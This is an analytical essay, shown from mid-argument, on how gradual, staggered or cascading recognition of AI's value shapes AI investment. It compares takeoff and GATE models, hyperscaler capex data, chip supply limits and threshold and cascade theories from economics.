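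The essay's numbers are shaky. One commenter objected that it put the cost of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at $100 million to $1 billion, when about $20 million was more likely. The author accepted the criticism of the cost estimates and said that the investment and revenue totals used for *r* covered AI very broadly and did not represent frontier research. Errors in the investment total have a large effect because *r* varies with investment to the power of 1.5. If true investment in 2021 was half of the assumed figure, *r* is 2.8 times as high and everything happens 2.8 times as fast. The author also had too little data to estimate how *ρ* changes over time, the part of the model that would describe a gradual response.

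Under reinvestment, spending depends only on what AI has already earned, so a company with excellent prospects and no revenue would contribute nothing. AI output also can't fall, because the equation has no negative terms for chips wearing out or customers leaving. Adding those terms would let spending shrink after a bad year, which can't happen when spending follows a timetable. But no amendment to the equation would let anyone pay today for a product that will sell in ten years.

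### A planner who knows the future

GATE goes to the other extreme. An imaginary planner knows how AI and the economy will develop and chooses the investment path that is best for a typical household. In *GATE*, the planner maximises

∫ *e*^(−(*β*−*g*)*t*) × (*c*(*t*)^(1−*η*) − 1)/(1−*η*) *dt*,

where *c* is consumption per person, *β* is how much people discount the future, and *g* is population growth. A higher *η* makes households less willing to give up consumption now in exchange for more later. Each year the planner divides world output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. A dollar goes to AI if the later consumption it makes possible is worth more, after discounting, than a dollar of consumption today.

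Money spent on chips adds to a stock of computing power, *Q*:

*dQ*/*dt* = new computing power − 0.3 × *Q*.

The second term means that chips fail or go out of date at a rate of 30% a year. Better software makes the whole stock of chips more useful at once, but hardware improvements only affect chips bought later.

The planner can't buy unlimited chips at the normal price, because factories are hard to expand. If *u* is two years' worth of new computing power divided by the existing stock, the average price of new chips, as a multiple of the normal price, is

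((1 + *u*)^4 − 1)/(4*u*).

The two years and the exponent of 4 are default settings that Epoch AI explains in the model's documentation. The two years come from the time it takes to build a chip factory. The exponent is a judgement that computing capacity is much harder to expand than ordinary capital, which has an exponent of 2. The formula implies these prices:

| New computing power each year, as a share of the stock | Net growth of the stock | Average price, as a multiple of normal | Price of the last chip bought |
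|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 20% | 3.8 | 8 |
| 100% | 70% | 10 | 27 |
| 200% | 170% | 39 | 125 |

These costs limit the number of chips bought far more than they limit spending. From the third row to the fourth, the number of chips doubles and the bill becomes nearly eight times as large. A planner who badly wants more computing power will pay the higher prices, so these costs raise total spending.

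When Epoch AI announced *GATE* in March 2025, the model's default run immediately invested about 20% of world output in AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Three months later, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) put the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. In GATE's documentation, actual spending at the start of the simulation is about $200 billion, so the planner's $25 trillion is 125 times as much. If the world had been doubling its stock of chips each year, a budget 125 times larger would buy only 4.5 times as many chips at GATE's prices.

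Such a large sum can make sense for the planner because full automation would take over much of the work that now earns people about $50 trillion a year. Suppose automation is 15 years away and would add that much to annual output. Bringing it forward by one year would gain $50 trillion at that point, which is worth about $24 trillion today at a discount rate of 5%. A private investor who requires a 15% return and expects to keep 5% of the gain would value the same year at about $300 billion. With these illustrative figures, the planner would pay about 80 times as much as the investor, even though both know the same facts about AI.

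Potlogea and Ho consider several explanations for the gap besides low private returns. Investors may doubt that AI can do every task, expect governments to restrict AI or tax its profits heavily, or worry about the cost of robots for physical work. They may also dislike gambling on unknown odds, assume that life will go on as normal, or copy each other. The model could also be wrong in ways that investors can see. Only the psychological explanations resemble Davidson's idea that people have yet to wake up.

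GATE has an optional setting for low private returns, the "R&D wedge", which scales down the benefit of research investment. Potlogea and Ho report that it barely changes the $25 trillion figure, and they infer that low private returns can't be the full explanation. The test is weaker than it seems, because the wedge applies only to hardware and software research. It doesn't change the planner's reward for buying chips, and the investor's share of that reward would have to shrink for low private returns to be the explanation.

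Doubt about how much AI can automate has a larger effect. Potlogea and Ho combined a wedge of 10 with a planner who sees a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. Initial investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still more than $15 trillion. They are unsure why actual spending is so much lower, and take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. Epoch AI itself advises against reading GATE's quantities as forecasts, and warns that the model's numerical solver becomes unreliable for some settings.

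The setting for doubt also brings back something like a trigger. The planner starts with a list of possible limits to automation and rules each one out when AI passes it. In the documentation's example, the planner gives a 50% chance to a limit of half of all tasks, 30% to a limit of four-fifths, and 20% to full automation. These odds stay fixed until AI passes 50%. The chance of full automation then jumps to 40% under the formula in *GATE*, which keeps the remaining odds in proportion. The documentation gives 45% because it splits the discarded probability equally. Either way, the planner's beliefs change in one step at a fixed level of capability, and the planner adjusts the budget in response.

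The default version is more abrupt still, although every equation in it is continuous. The planner knows from the first day that AI will eventually do everything, so spending never lags behind AI's value. According to *GATE*'s announcement, the investment comes before AI creates much value. The stock of chips can grow only as fast as purchases allow, but the planner can set the yearly budget at any level that output permits. Adjustment costs do not prevent a jump in that budget, because they depend on how fast the stock is growing, not on the previous year's spending. The simulation therefore opens with a one-time jump from about $200 billion to $25 trillion, as if the planner had first noticed AI's potential that day. To make spending climb gradually, a modeller would have to add a cost of changing the budget itself, or a planner who learns a little from each new system.

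GATE's planner can cut spending later, and would do so if chips stopped being worth their price. But even with the model's uncertainty setting switched on, the true limit to automation is always the highest of the possible limits listed, so any surprise is a good one and the model can't produce an investment bust caused by disappointment.

### Reading beliefs from investment

Wachter and Wachter infer what firms believe about AI's productivity from what they spend. Their estimate of a 2.7-fold boom rests on a model in which the amount of AI capital a firm wants is proportional to AI's productivity. In that model, firms that suddenly want 2.7 times as much capital must think AI has become 2.7 times as productive.

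The calculation takes Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together. They invested $155 billion in 2022. If equipment lasts four years and investment was just replacing what wore out, they owned $620 billion of it. Their investment from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, including forecasts. That money has to replace the first year's wear, raise the stock from 1 to *m* times its old size, and then cover three years of wear on the larger stock:

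620 × (0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 3 × 0.25*m*) = 2,452.

Solving this gives *m* = 2.69.

Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030, which they choose to express the greatest uncertainty. They treat the two years as independent, so there is a 25% chance of no further boom, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. By 2030, AI has added about 5%, 20% or 58% to GDP in these three cases. For later years, they infer a yearly chance of about 4% from share prices. The dividend yield of the S&P 500 index of large American companies is about 1% and investors require a real return of about 8%, so investors must expect dividends to grow about 7% a year. A boom that adds 169% to productivity produces that average growth if it has a 4% chance of arriving each year. This inference assumes that dividends across the whole index grow as fast as the AI sector,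 which is a strong assumption for retailers and banks.

So investment data yield only the 2.7, and that figure depends heavily on numbers that were forecasts when the paper appeared in June 2026. Only a quarter of the $2,452 billion comes from the completed years, 2024 and 2025, and 44% is an estimate for 2027, for which none of the five firms had given formal guidance. The starting point is also uncertain, because the 2022 figure includes Amazon's warehouses and other spending unrelated to AI. If only half of that figure was for AI and the other half stayed constant, the implied boom would be 4.4-fold. The required return matters less, since a fall from 15% to 10% would raise the desired capital stock by 22%, far short of the 169% to be explained.

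A more basic worry is that firms can spend heavily for reasons other than a belief in AI's productivity. Wachter and Wachter discuss a bubble like the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, and a race in which each firm builds as if it will win the whole market. To allow for such a race, they repeat the calculation for each firm, assuming it expects to be the only survivor. They find that each firm's spending alone still implies a large boom, with sizes from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This only partly answers the objection, because five firms that each expect to be the sole survivor can't all be right. Spending could also understate what firms believe about AI, because cautious managers may invest less than they think is justified.

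Spending can fall in this model if an anticipated boom doesn't arrive. In 2028, firms learn that another boom has a 50% chance of arriving the next year. That prospect alone raises the capital they want from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion, and they invest $1,715 billion. If the boom comes, investment rises to $5,758 billion in 2029. If it doesn't, investment falls to $741 billion and, with no further booms, settles at $441 billion a year. Firms know how productive AI is now and the odds of a boom in the coming year, but not whether it will happen. They therefore invest before AI has delivered the gains and cut back if it fails to, which neither the reinvestment equation nor GATE can reproduce.

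For studying recognition, the weakness of Wachter and Wachter's calculation is its timing. They suppose that AI's productivity rose all at once before 2024 and that firms responded without delay. Firms would then have invested about $1,200 billion in 2024 and $417 billion in each of the next three years. The actual and forecast figures have the same total but rise each year, from $226 billion to $381 billion, $755 billion and $1,090 billion. The usual remedy is to make rapid expansion costly, but Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that with the standard version of that cost, investment still starts high and then slows. Rising investment could mean that firms became more convinced each year, or that they were convinced early and had to wait for chips, buildings and electricity. The calculation uses only the four-year total, so it gives the same answer in both cases.

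## What do gradual and staggered recognition each do to total spending?

Total AI spending can speed up because every spender becomes steadily more willing to pay, or because spenders who had held back join in one at a time. Either could produce the year-by-year rise in investment that Wachter and Wachter's model doesn't reproduce, but total spending grows differently in each case. The calculations here take the dates of recognition as given, although in practice one company's spending may prompt another's.

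In the examples, spending grows at a continuous rate of 20% a year before recognition and 70% after it. This means it rises by 22% over a full year before recognition and doubles every year afterward. The faster rate is high but not absurd. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, which is a continuous rate of 61%.

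### A gradual rise in the growth rate

Let *g*₀ be the growth rate before recognition and *g*₁ the rate after it. Suppose that in the gradual response, the growth rate rises linearly from *g*₀ to *g*₁ over *w* years, centered on the date of the single switch. The two paths are easiest to compare in logarithms, because a growth rate is the slope of log spending.

1. In the first half of the climb, the switch path is still growing at *g*₀. The gradual path's extra growth starts at zero and reaches (*g*₁ − *g*₀)/2 on the switch date, so it averages (*g*₁ − *g*₀)/4.
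2. This lasts for *w*/2 years, which puts the gradual path ahead by (*g*₁ − *g*₀)*w*/8.
3. In the second half, the switch path grows at *g*₁ and the gradual path is the slower one. Its shortfall starts at (*g*₁ − *g*₀)/2 and shrinks to zero, so it loses exactly the lead it had gained.
4. From then on, the two paths coincide.

If growth rises from 20% to 70% over four years, the lead peaks at 0.5 × 4/8 = 0.25 in logarithms, a factor of *e*^0.25 ≈ 1.28.

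| Years from the switch date | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of the gradual path | 0% | 6% | 28% | 6% | 0% |

Although the gradual path loses its lead in annual spending, its total over the four years is still higher. If spending on the switch path is $100 billion a year on the switch date, that path totals about $601 billion over the four years, and the gradual path totals $43 billion more. Buyers keep the additional chips until they wear out.

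The peak is higher when growth climbs for longer or by more. In the first section's illustrative economy, growth climbed from 20% to 50% over ten years, so the formula gives a log difference of 0.3 × 10/8 = 0.375, which corresponds to the 45% gap between the two paths.

The paths meet again only if the climb is centred on the switch date. If the four-year climb starts on that date, because people begin to respond only when AI reaches the trigger, its midpoint is two years late. Each year of delay lowers the natural logarithm of spending by 0.5, so spending ends up at *e*^(−1) = 0.37 times the switch path and stays at that ratio for as long as both keep growing at 70%. If the climb ends on the switch date instead, spending stays at 2.7 times the switch path. A modeller who replaces Davidson's 6% trigger with a gradual response therefore has to decide whether 6% marks the start, the middle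 or the end of the response, and that decision can matter more than the choice between a gradual response and a switch.

The shape of the climb can have the same effect. An increase in the growth rate adds to log spending in every later year, so once the climb is over, a gradual rise has the same effect on spending as a single switch at the average date of its increases. If growth rises in a straight line, that date is the midpoint of the climb. If investors respond slowly at first and then rush, so that the increase in growth is proportional to the square of the time since the climb began, the average date is two-thirds of the way through. A four-year climb of this kind, centred on the switch date, leaves spending permanently 28% lower than a single switch would.

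### Buyers who switch at different dates

Now suppose that several buyers each have their own switch. Buyer *i* starts with a share *a*ᵢ of total spending and switches in year *T*ᵢ. If total spending starts at *S*, then after the switch this buyer spends

*a*ᵢ × *S* × exp(*g*₀*T*ᵢ + *g*₁(*t* − *T*ᵢ)) = *a*ᵢ × *S* × exp(*g*₁*t*) × exp(−(*g*₁ − *g*₀)*T*ᵢ).

Once everyone has switched, we can add the buyers together and ask which single date *T* would have led to the same total. The terms *S* and exp(*g*₁*t*) cancel, which leaves

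*T* = −ln(sum of *a*ᵢ exp(−(*g*₁ − *g*₀)*T*ᵢ)) / (*g*₁ − *g*₀).

If three buyers of equal size switch in years 0, 3 and 6, the values of e^(−0.5t) are 1, 0.223 and 0.050, which average 0.424. A single switch would give the same value at year −ln(0.424)/0.5, or about 1.7, which is earlier than the average of the three dates, year 3.

| Spending, $ billions a year | Year 0 | Year 3 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
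| Buyer A, switches in year 0 | 33 | 272 | 2,223 |
| Buyer B, switches in year 3 | 33 | 61 | 496 |
| Buyer C, switches in year 6 | 33 | 61 | 111 |
| All three | 100 | 394 | 2,830 |
| Single switch in year 3 | 100 | 182 | 1,488 |
| Single switch in year 1.7 | 100 | 346 | 2,830 |

Total spending ends up 1.9 times as high as if everyone had switched in year 3, and the ratio holds as long as spending keeps growing at 70%. The single switch date that would give the same total is earlier than the average date because growth compounds. Switching three years earlier multiplies a buyer's later spending by 4.5 and switching three years later divides it by 4.5, so the early buyer adds many more dollars than the late buyer subtracts.

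The growth rate of total spending is 20% plus 50 percentage points times the share of current spending from buyers who have already switched. When buyer A switches, growth rises from 20% to 37%. It then climbs to 55% by year 3 because A's share of the total is rising, even though no other buyer switches in those years. By the time C switches, growth is already 68%, and C adds only two points. Three sudden switches thus produce something close to a gradual response, with most of the acceleration at the beginning.

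The effect grows roughly with the square of the spread in dates. With a standard deviation of one year, the equivalent date is about three months before the average date, and spending ends up 13% higher. With a standard deviation of two years, it is about a year before the average, and spending ends up 65% higher.

The equivalent date also depends on each buyer's starting share of spending. If A starts with only 5%, B with 35% and C with 60%, the equivalent date is year 3.7, while the average date weighted by starting spending is year 4.65. The early buyer still ends up with 32% of the total.

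Neither a gradual nor a staggered pattern has much effect where recognition hardly changes the growth rate. With the rates that Davidson chose for three of the FTM's budgets, the differences are small:

| Budget | Change in growth | Peak lead of a four-year gradual rise | Lasting excess if thirds switch in years 0, 3 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative economy | 50 points | 28% | 90% |
| Inputs to hardware research | 13 points | 7% | 5% |
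| Labour in software research | 5 points | 3% | 1% |
| World spending on computation | 2 points | 1% | 0.1% |

Davidson's single date is therefore a harmless simplification for world spending on computation, if his growth rates are right. The simplification matters more for the budget of the largest training run. If wake-up comes after 2030, growth in that budget rises from about 20% a year, the pace of world spending on computation, to an initial 97%, and a four-year gradual rise would put the budget up to 47% ahead of its level under a single switch. One developer funds the largest run, so its budget depends on whichever developer can pay most, often one that switched early, rather than on the sum across buyers.

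The 1.9-fold result depends on late buyers never catching up. In year 3, buyer A spends 4.5 times as much as buyer B. To catch up by year 6, B would have to grow its spending at 120% a year while A's grew at 70%. A rich company could do that from a small base, and if all late buyers did, total spending would end up the same as if everyone had switched in year 0.

The formula also applies only to buyers who can replace one another, such as cloud companies that each pay for their own data centres. It doesn't apply to an investor, a developer and a chip maker, since the same dollar passes through all three. The buyers must also be able to expand without limiting one another's purchases. That was roughly the case when Davidson wrote *Takeoff speeds report*, which suggested that the market for AI chips was probably growing by about 30% a year because manufacturers were making them in place of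 other chips. As long as there are plenty of other chips to displace, one buyer's order doesn't prevent another's.

### When buyers share a limited supply of chips

Suppose the same three buyers follow the same budgets, but factories can increase deliveries by at most 40% a year. Buyer A's switch pushes growth in total demand above 40% after seven months. From then on, deliveries grow at 40% whatever B and C decide. By year 6, the buyers spend $2,830 billion on chips that would have cost $1,092 billion at the original prices, so each chip costs 2.6 times as much.

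If all three buyers had switched in year 0, they would have received only 1% more chips in year 6. The number of chips depends almost entirely on when the first buyer switched, if that buyer is large. A buyer with 5% of spending, acting alone, would need about five years to use up the factories' spare growth.

While buyer C waits to switch, its budget grows from $61 billion to $111 billion between years 3 and 6, but it gets 16% fewer chips because A and B bid up the price. When C switches, its extra spending raises the price further, and C gets chips that would have gone to A and B, so the total number of chips doesn't increase.

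Advance orders make matters worse for latecomers. If early buyers have reserved 80 of next year's 100 chips at $1 each, and late buyers double their budget for the rest from $20 to $40, the late buyers still get 20 chips but pay $2 for each. Total spending rises by 20%, and the number of chips doesn't change. By August 2026, large technology companies had committed nearly $2 trillion to future supplies, according to *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026). Fitzgerald reports that Google alone had purchase commitments of $924 billion at the end of September, more than four times the $195 billion to $205 billion it planned to invest in 2026. These orders may eventually help latecomers, because they give suppliers a reason to build factories.

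Prices in 2026 fit this account fairly well:

- The research firm behind SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that rents for the H100 had risen by 40% early in the year, as Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to over $25 billion in one quarter. Paying more for a chip that already exists decides who uses it and does not create another.
- In China, TrendForce reported, Alibaba raised some of its prices for AI computing by 5% to 34%, though its competitor JD Cloud did not follow.
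- Microsoft blamed dearer memory and other components for $25 billion of a planned $190 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. The same equipment would have cost $165 billion at the old prices.
- Amazon raised its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion and attributed the whole increase to memory, as Chen (2026) reported in *Amazon lifts 2026 capex to US$220 billion*. If so, a budget 10% larger buys no additional machines.
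- Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, likewise said that most of its increase came from component costs, in remarks that China Daily (2026) quoted.

Companies have some reason to blame suppliers when shareholders dislike a bigger budget, but the rents come from a different part of the market and support the same conclusion.

A strict cap exaggerates the problem, because high prices bring out some extra supply. In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson imagined a buyer who wanted to spend $100 billion on AI chips when Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $10 billion a year, and who would have had to settle for chips poorly suited to AI. Davidson still expected more money to attract some extra workers and production, but with less effect the further demand ran ahead of supply. Under GATE's adjustment costs, if the world is already doubling its stock of chips each year, a budget 1.9 times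 as large buys only about 26% more new chips. Staggered buyers could then spend nearly twice as much as buyers who all switch at the average date, but get only a quarter more computing power.

The shared-cap case fits when AI uses most of the supply of some bottleneck input, such as advanced memory, and new factories are still years away. The formula for independent buyers is a better guide before then, and again once new factories can open as fast as buyers want them.

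### When every supplier is necessary

A new data centre takes capital, chips, electricity and permits, and more of one rarely makes up for a lack of another. If we measure each input by how much data-centre construction it could support, the amount that companies can build is

construction = the smallest of (capital, chips, electricity, permits).

Suppose three inputs start in balance, each sufficient for $100 billion of construction a year. Each input grows at 20% a year until its supplier recognises AI's value, and at 70% afterwards. The suppliers switch in years 0, 3 and 6. Construction grows at 20% until year 6 because the slowest input limits it. It then stands at $332 billion, compared with $2,830 billion for the independent buyers with the same three dates. The equivalent single-switch date is the last of the three, so bringing the earliest one forward makes no difference.

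This limits useful construction, but recorded spending can exceed the limit for a while. A company may buy chips before it has the electricity to run them because it fears losing its place in the queue. It would then report high capital spending while the chips sat idle.

Spare capacity at the last supplier to switch lets the others expand freely for a time. If that supplier is an electricity company with enough power for twice as many data centres as are being built, power becomes the limit only about 17 months after the second supplier switches.

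How quickly an input can grow also matters. New chip factories and power stations take years to build, so a supplier that recognises AI's value early may still deliver late. Each input arrives when its supplier has recognised AI's value and then finished building, and the last input to arrive limits how fast everyone can expand. If a chip maker recognises AI in year 2 and takes four years to open a factory, its new chips arrive in year 6. They cause a longer delay than an electricity company that recognises AI in year 4 and connects new sites by year 5.

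Permits can have the opposite effect. If the last actor is a government that can approve every waiting project in a week, construction can jump from $332 billion in year 6 to $1,488 billion, the amount that the second-slowest input could support by then. Total spending would then make a one-time jump of the kind that Davidson left out of the FTM, even though none of the companies involved had suddenly changed its plans.

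Recent shortages show that missing inputs hold up spending. In October 2026, Microsoft cut its expected capital spending for the year by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because capacity from other companies was arriving late, as Fitzgerald reports. The processor maker Intel told investors that shortages of packaging, memory and other components had limited its shipments, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026). But Microsoft's cut was only 3% of its budget, and we can't tell from either case when the suppliers recognised AI's value. A memory maker could have recognised it as early as Microsoft did and still be waiting for its new factory.

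Real supply chains combine both arrangements, because companies doing the same job can replace one another but every job is necessary. A modeller can handle this by finding the equivalent date for each group of companies and taking the latest. Suppose three cloud companies of equal size switch in years 0, 3 and 6, three memory makers in years 2, 4 and 6, and two electricity companies in years 4 and 5, with each supplier's date marking its first extra delivery. With the same growth rates as before, the equivalent dates are 1.7 for cloud, 3.4 for memory and 4.4 for electricity, so construction eventually follows the path of a single switch in year 4.4. If both electricity companies switched a year earlier, the whole path would come a year earlier. Memory and electricity would then both have an equivalent date of about 3.4, so any further gain would require both groups to switch earlier.

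## When do separate decisions add up to a sudden change?

The three-year gap between the buyers' switches in the last section's examples was an assumption. In practice, the timing depends on how much value each buyer wants to see from AI before spending more, how quickly AI delivers that value, and whether one buyer's decision affects the next buyer's.

### Actors who decide alone

Suppose each actor has a bar, which is the amount AI must visibly earn or save before that actor switches to faster spending, and ignores everyone else. Bars probably differ by multiples, so it makes sense to measure them in orders of magnitude. If the logarithms of the bars follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, and AI's shown value grows by *v* orders of magnitude a year, then recognition dates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of *s*/*v* years. The middle 80% of actors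 move within

2.56 × *s*/*v* years.

If *s* is half an order of magnitude, the most cautious of this middle group wants 19 times as much value as the most eager. They act 2.6 years apart if value grows by half an order of magnitude a year, but only 0.6 years apart if it grows by two orders of magnitude a year. Fast progress makes staggered recognition look like a switch, even though the actors disagree as much as before. At the faster pace and with the last section's growth rates, a model with a single switch at the average date would be wrong by less than a week.

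Either pace is possible. On the FTM's automation curve, going from 5% to 10% of tasks takes 0.57 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Effective compute now grows fifteenfold a year, so this takes about six months. Value then grows by roughly 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, and the middle 80% move within about two years, which is a large part of the three-year takeoff Davidson expects. But for one quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at a rate of 1.8 orders of magnitude a year, which would shorten the two years to under nine months. One company's best quarter probably overstates growth across AI as a whole, and the value of *s* is a guess.

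Institutional delays that vary between actors limit how short the window can get. If the time from an actor's decision to its first extra spending has a standard deviation of six months and is unrelated to the actor's bar, the window at the faster pace is 1.4 years, more than twice as long as before. At the slower pace, it grows only from 2.6 years to 2.9.

A sudden change can also happen without actors copying each other. If one demonstration raised AI's shown value tenfold overnight, from one standard deviation below the average threshold to one above it, 68% of actors would respond at once, each because its own threshold had been met.

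### Why a profitable investment can wait

An actor's threshold for investing can be well above the break-even point. Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion and will be worth $150 billion if demand for AI proves strong or $70 billion if it proves weak. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the company will know in a year which one to expect. Building now has an expected profit of $10 billion. If the company waits, it can build only if demand is strong, which gives it an even chance of a $50 billion profit and no risk of a loss. At a 10% discount rate, that option is worth about $23 billion today, so the company should wait even though it would expect a profit from building now.

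This is the option value of postponing an irreversible investment. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) derived a formula for it and found in simulations that it can be large. *The New Option View of Investment* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1995) gave a simple introduction to the approach and explained how it differs from the orthodox theory of investment. If we scale up both outcomes in the example together, the company should build immediately only once the data centre's expected worth reaches about $143 billion. If the outcomes are closer together, say $130 billion and $90 billion, the threshold is about $118 billion.

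Two companies with the same estimate of AI's average worth can have different thresholds for acting on it because one is less sure of the estimate. This tends to spread out the dates on which companies act. The exception is news that settles the same doubt for every company, because they all lose their reason to wait within the same month.

### When one decision lowers the next actor's bar

Let *y* be the logarithm of AI's shown value, *F*(*y*) the share of actors whose bar is at or below it, and *x* the share who have moved. Suppose an actor's bar would fall by *b* orders of magnitude if everyone else moved. When a share *x* has moved, the bar is lower by *bx*, which has the same effect as raising AI's value by that much. The share therefore settles where

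*x* = *F*(*y* + *bx*).

The solutions of this equation are its fixed points. The share can jump when *b* is greater than about 2.5*s*. If another 1% of actors move, every bar falls by 0.01*b*. Where bars are most crowded, a normal distribution has about 0.4/*s* of the actors per order of magnitude, so the lower bars bring in a further 0.01*b* × 0.4/*s* of the actors. When *b* is above about 2.5*s*, that is more than 1%, so each group of movers brings in a larger one.

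The table shows the share who have moved as AI's value rises, with *s* set to half an order of magnitude. At that value of *s*, the jump occurs only if *b* exceeds 1.25.

| AI's shown value, as a share of the median bar | No influence | *b* = 1 | *b* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 15% | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| 20% | 8% | 13% | 91% |
| 30% | 15% | 41% | 97% |
| 50% | 27% | 87% | 99% |
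| 100% | 50% | 97% | over 99% |

In the last column, the share has three fixed points when value is about 18% of the median bar: 14%, 50% and 86%. The share is stable at 14% and 86%, but any small change moves it away from 50%. As value rises, the low and middle fixed points approach each other, meet at 27% and disappear. The share then rises from 27% to 90%, the only fixed point left.

A sudden change requires actors to influence one another strongly. A *b* of 1.25 means that an actor who would wait for $1.8 trillion of value if nobody else had moved would act at $100 billion if everybody else had. Weaker influence still brings the dates closer together. Between the first 10% and the first 90% of movers, the bar for acting falls by 0.8*b* orders of magnitude, so the window shrinks to (2.56*s* − 0.8*b*)/*v* years. With *b* = 1 and value growing by half an order of magnitude a year, the window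 is just under one year, compared with 2.6 years without influence. In annual spending data, a window that short would be hard to tell from a single switch.

The equation also leaves out reaction time. If actors respond to each other once a quarter, the supposed jump at *b* = 1.5 takes about a year to go from 10% to 90% at the slower pace of progress. At the faster pace it takes around six months, compared with less than eight months if actors don't influence each other. Copying matters most when AI improves slowly, because when progress is fast, AI passes everyone's bar before they have had time to watch one another.

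The underlying model comes from a sociology paper, Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which describes 100 people who will each join a riot once a certain number of others have. If one person needs no others, the next needs one, the next two, and so on up to 99, all 100 riot. If the person who needs one other instead needs two, only one person riots, although the two crowds are almost identical.

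Granovetter then gave the thresholds a normal distribution with an average of 25 and varied its standard deviation. The final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then leapt to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed 12.2. A jump can happen only if *b* exceeds 2.5*s*, and here *b* was 100 people, or about eight standard deviations. The jump occurred because the wider spread included a few people willing to go first. If people disagree widely about AI, a few early enthusiasts could likewise make a jump happen sooner. But wider disagreement also increases *s*, which raises the influence needed for any jump to occur.

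A smooth curve for *F* suits a crowd better than AI investment, where five companies own most of the computing power. Granovetter calculated that more than half of random crowds of 100 from a city with evenly spread thresholds would produce one rioter or none, because someone needed early in the chain would be missing. With five large spenders, a single gap between thresholds could hold up the rest for years. A surge in spending is therefore also poor evidence that most investors changed their minds.

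### Waiting for others to go first

One reason an actor's bar for investing falls is that another actor's investment reveals information. Everyone therefore has a motive to let someone else invest first. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) examines this motive.

A small version of their model has two companies. Beforehand, demand for AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. Each company has a 70% chance of finding a promising project if demand is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak. A project costs $60 billion. It returns $100 billion if demand is strong and nothing if it is weak.

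1. A company that finds a project puts the chance of strong demand at 70%, so investing now has an expected profit of $10 billion.
2. If it waits a year and sees the other company invest, it raises that chance to 84%, and its expected profit to about $24 billion.
3. If the other company were certain to act on any project it found, waiting would be worth about $13 billion today, so it would be better to wait.
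4. If both wait, neither learns anything. The balance is for each company to invest immediately with a probability of 77%, which makes waiting worth exactly $10 billion.
5. If neither invests in the first year, each takes the other's inaction as bad news and lowers the chance of strong demand to 58%. The project now has an expected loss, and neither company ever builds.

This last outcome happens about one time in twenty when both companies have projects. If the companies had shared what they knew, they would have been 84% confident and both would have built.

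Chamley and Gale found that when there are many companies, investment stays low for a while and then surges or collapses. Once a noticeable fraction has invested, the rest can work out whether investing is worthwhile and act on it together. Adding more companies only increases the number that wait. According to Ohio State University's lecture notes on the model, when there are many companies and waiting costs little, hardly any invest in a bad project, but good projects may go unbuilt. This favours representing recognition as a switch, though the switch may come late or never.

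Property markets can behave similarly. *Miracle on Sixth Avenue* (Caplin and Leahy, 1998) explains why a stretch of lower Sixth Avenue in New York stood underused for years and then revived quickly. In its model, each newcomer's experience informs the next.

### Following the crowd

Copying can go further, until actors ignore their own information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has a private hint, which is right with probability *p*, and sees what earlier people chose but not their hints. If the first two adopt, the third should adopt even with a discouraging hint, because the first two choices outweigh it. The fourth person learns nothing from the third, who would have adopted with either hint, so the fourth and everyone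 after are in the same position, which is called an informational cascade.

Cascades start quickly. If hints are right 70% of the time, one is under way after two people in 79% of cases and after four in 96%. The probability that it settles on the right choice is

*p*(*p* + 1) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²)),

or 75%. A person relying on a private hint alone would be right 70% of the time, so a thousand investors in a cascade are barely wiser than one.

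Better-informed actors make a cascade more abrupt if everyone can choose when to act. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes a model by Zhang in which everyone waits for the person with the most accurate information to act, then immediately follows. That person goes first because they have the least to gain from waiting. AI developers see their own models before outsiders do, so a large order from one of them might prompt other investors to follow at once, and all the investment would then depend on one company's judgement.

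Strategic delay and cascades both depend on choices that reveal little about an actor's beliefs. A budget can show how confident someone is, which a yes-or-no decision hides. The same 2021 survey covers a model by Gul and Lundholm in which actors choose an amount, and each choice fully reveals the actor's belief. No cascade forms, and with more than two actors, only the last two bunch together in time. Cloud companies are closer to this case because they publish their capital budgets to the nearest few billion dollars and revise them often. Cascades seem more likely among investors deciding whether to buy a first stake in an AI company, or governments deciding whether to have an AI programme.

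Results from earlier investments also slow the change. *Investment, Private Information, and Social Learning* (Cunningham, 2004) notes that models tend to produce gradual change when everyone has the same information and learns from how previous investments turned out. AI companies' revenue is evidence of this kind, and the more of it investors have, the less they need to guess from a rival's orders.

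### How recognition can reverse

Recognition can reverse when actors respond to shown value and to each other, unlike the FTM's permanent wake-up. In the table's last column, the share jumps when value reaches 19.4% of the median bar. If value then declines, the share slides to 73% before dropping suddenly to 10% when value reaches 16.3% of the bar. Just after the jump, a 16% drop in AI's earnings would be enough to undo it, but after another year of growth at half an order of magnitude a year, it would take a 74% drop.

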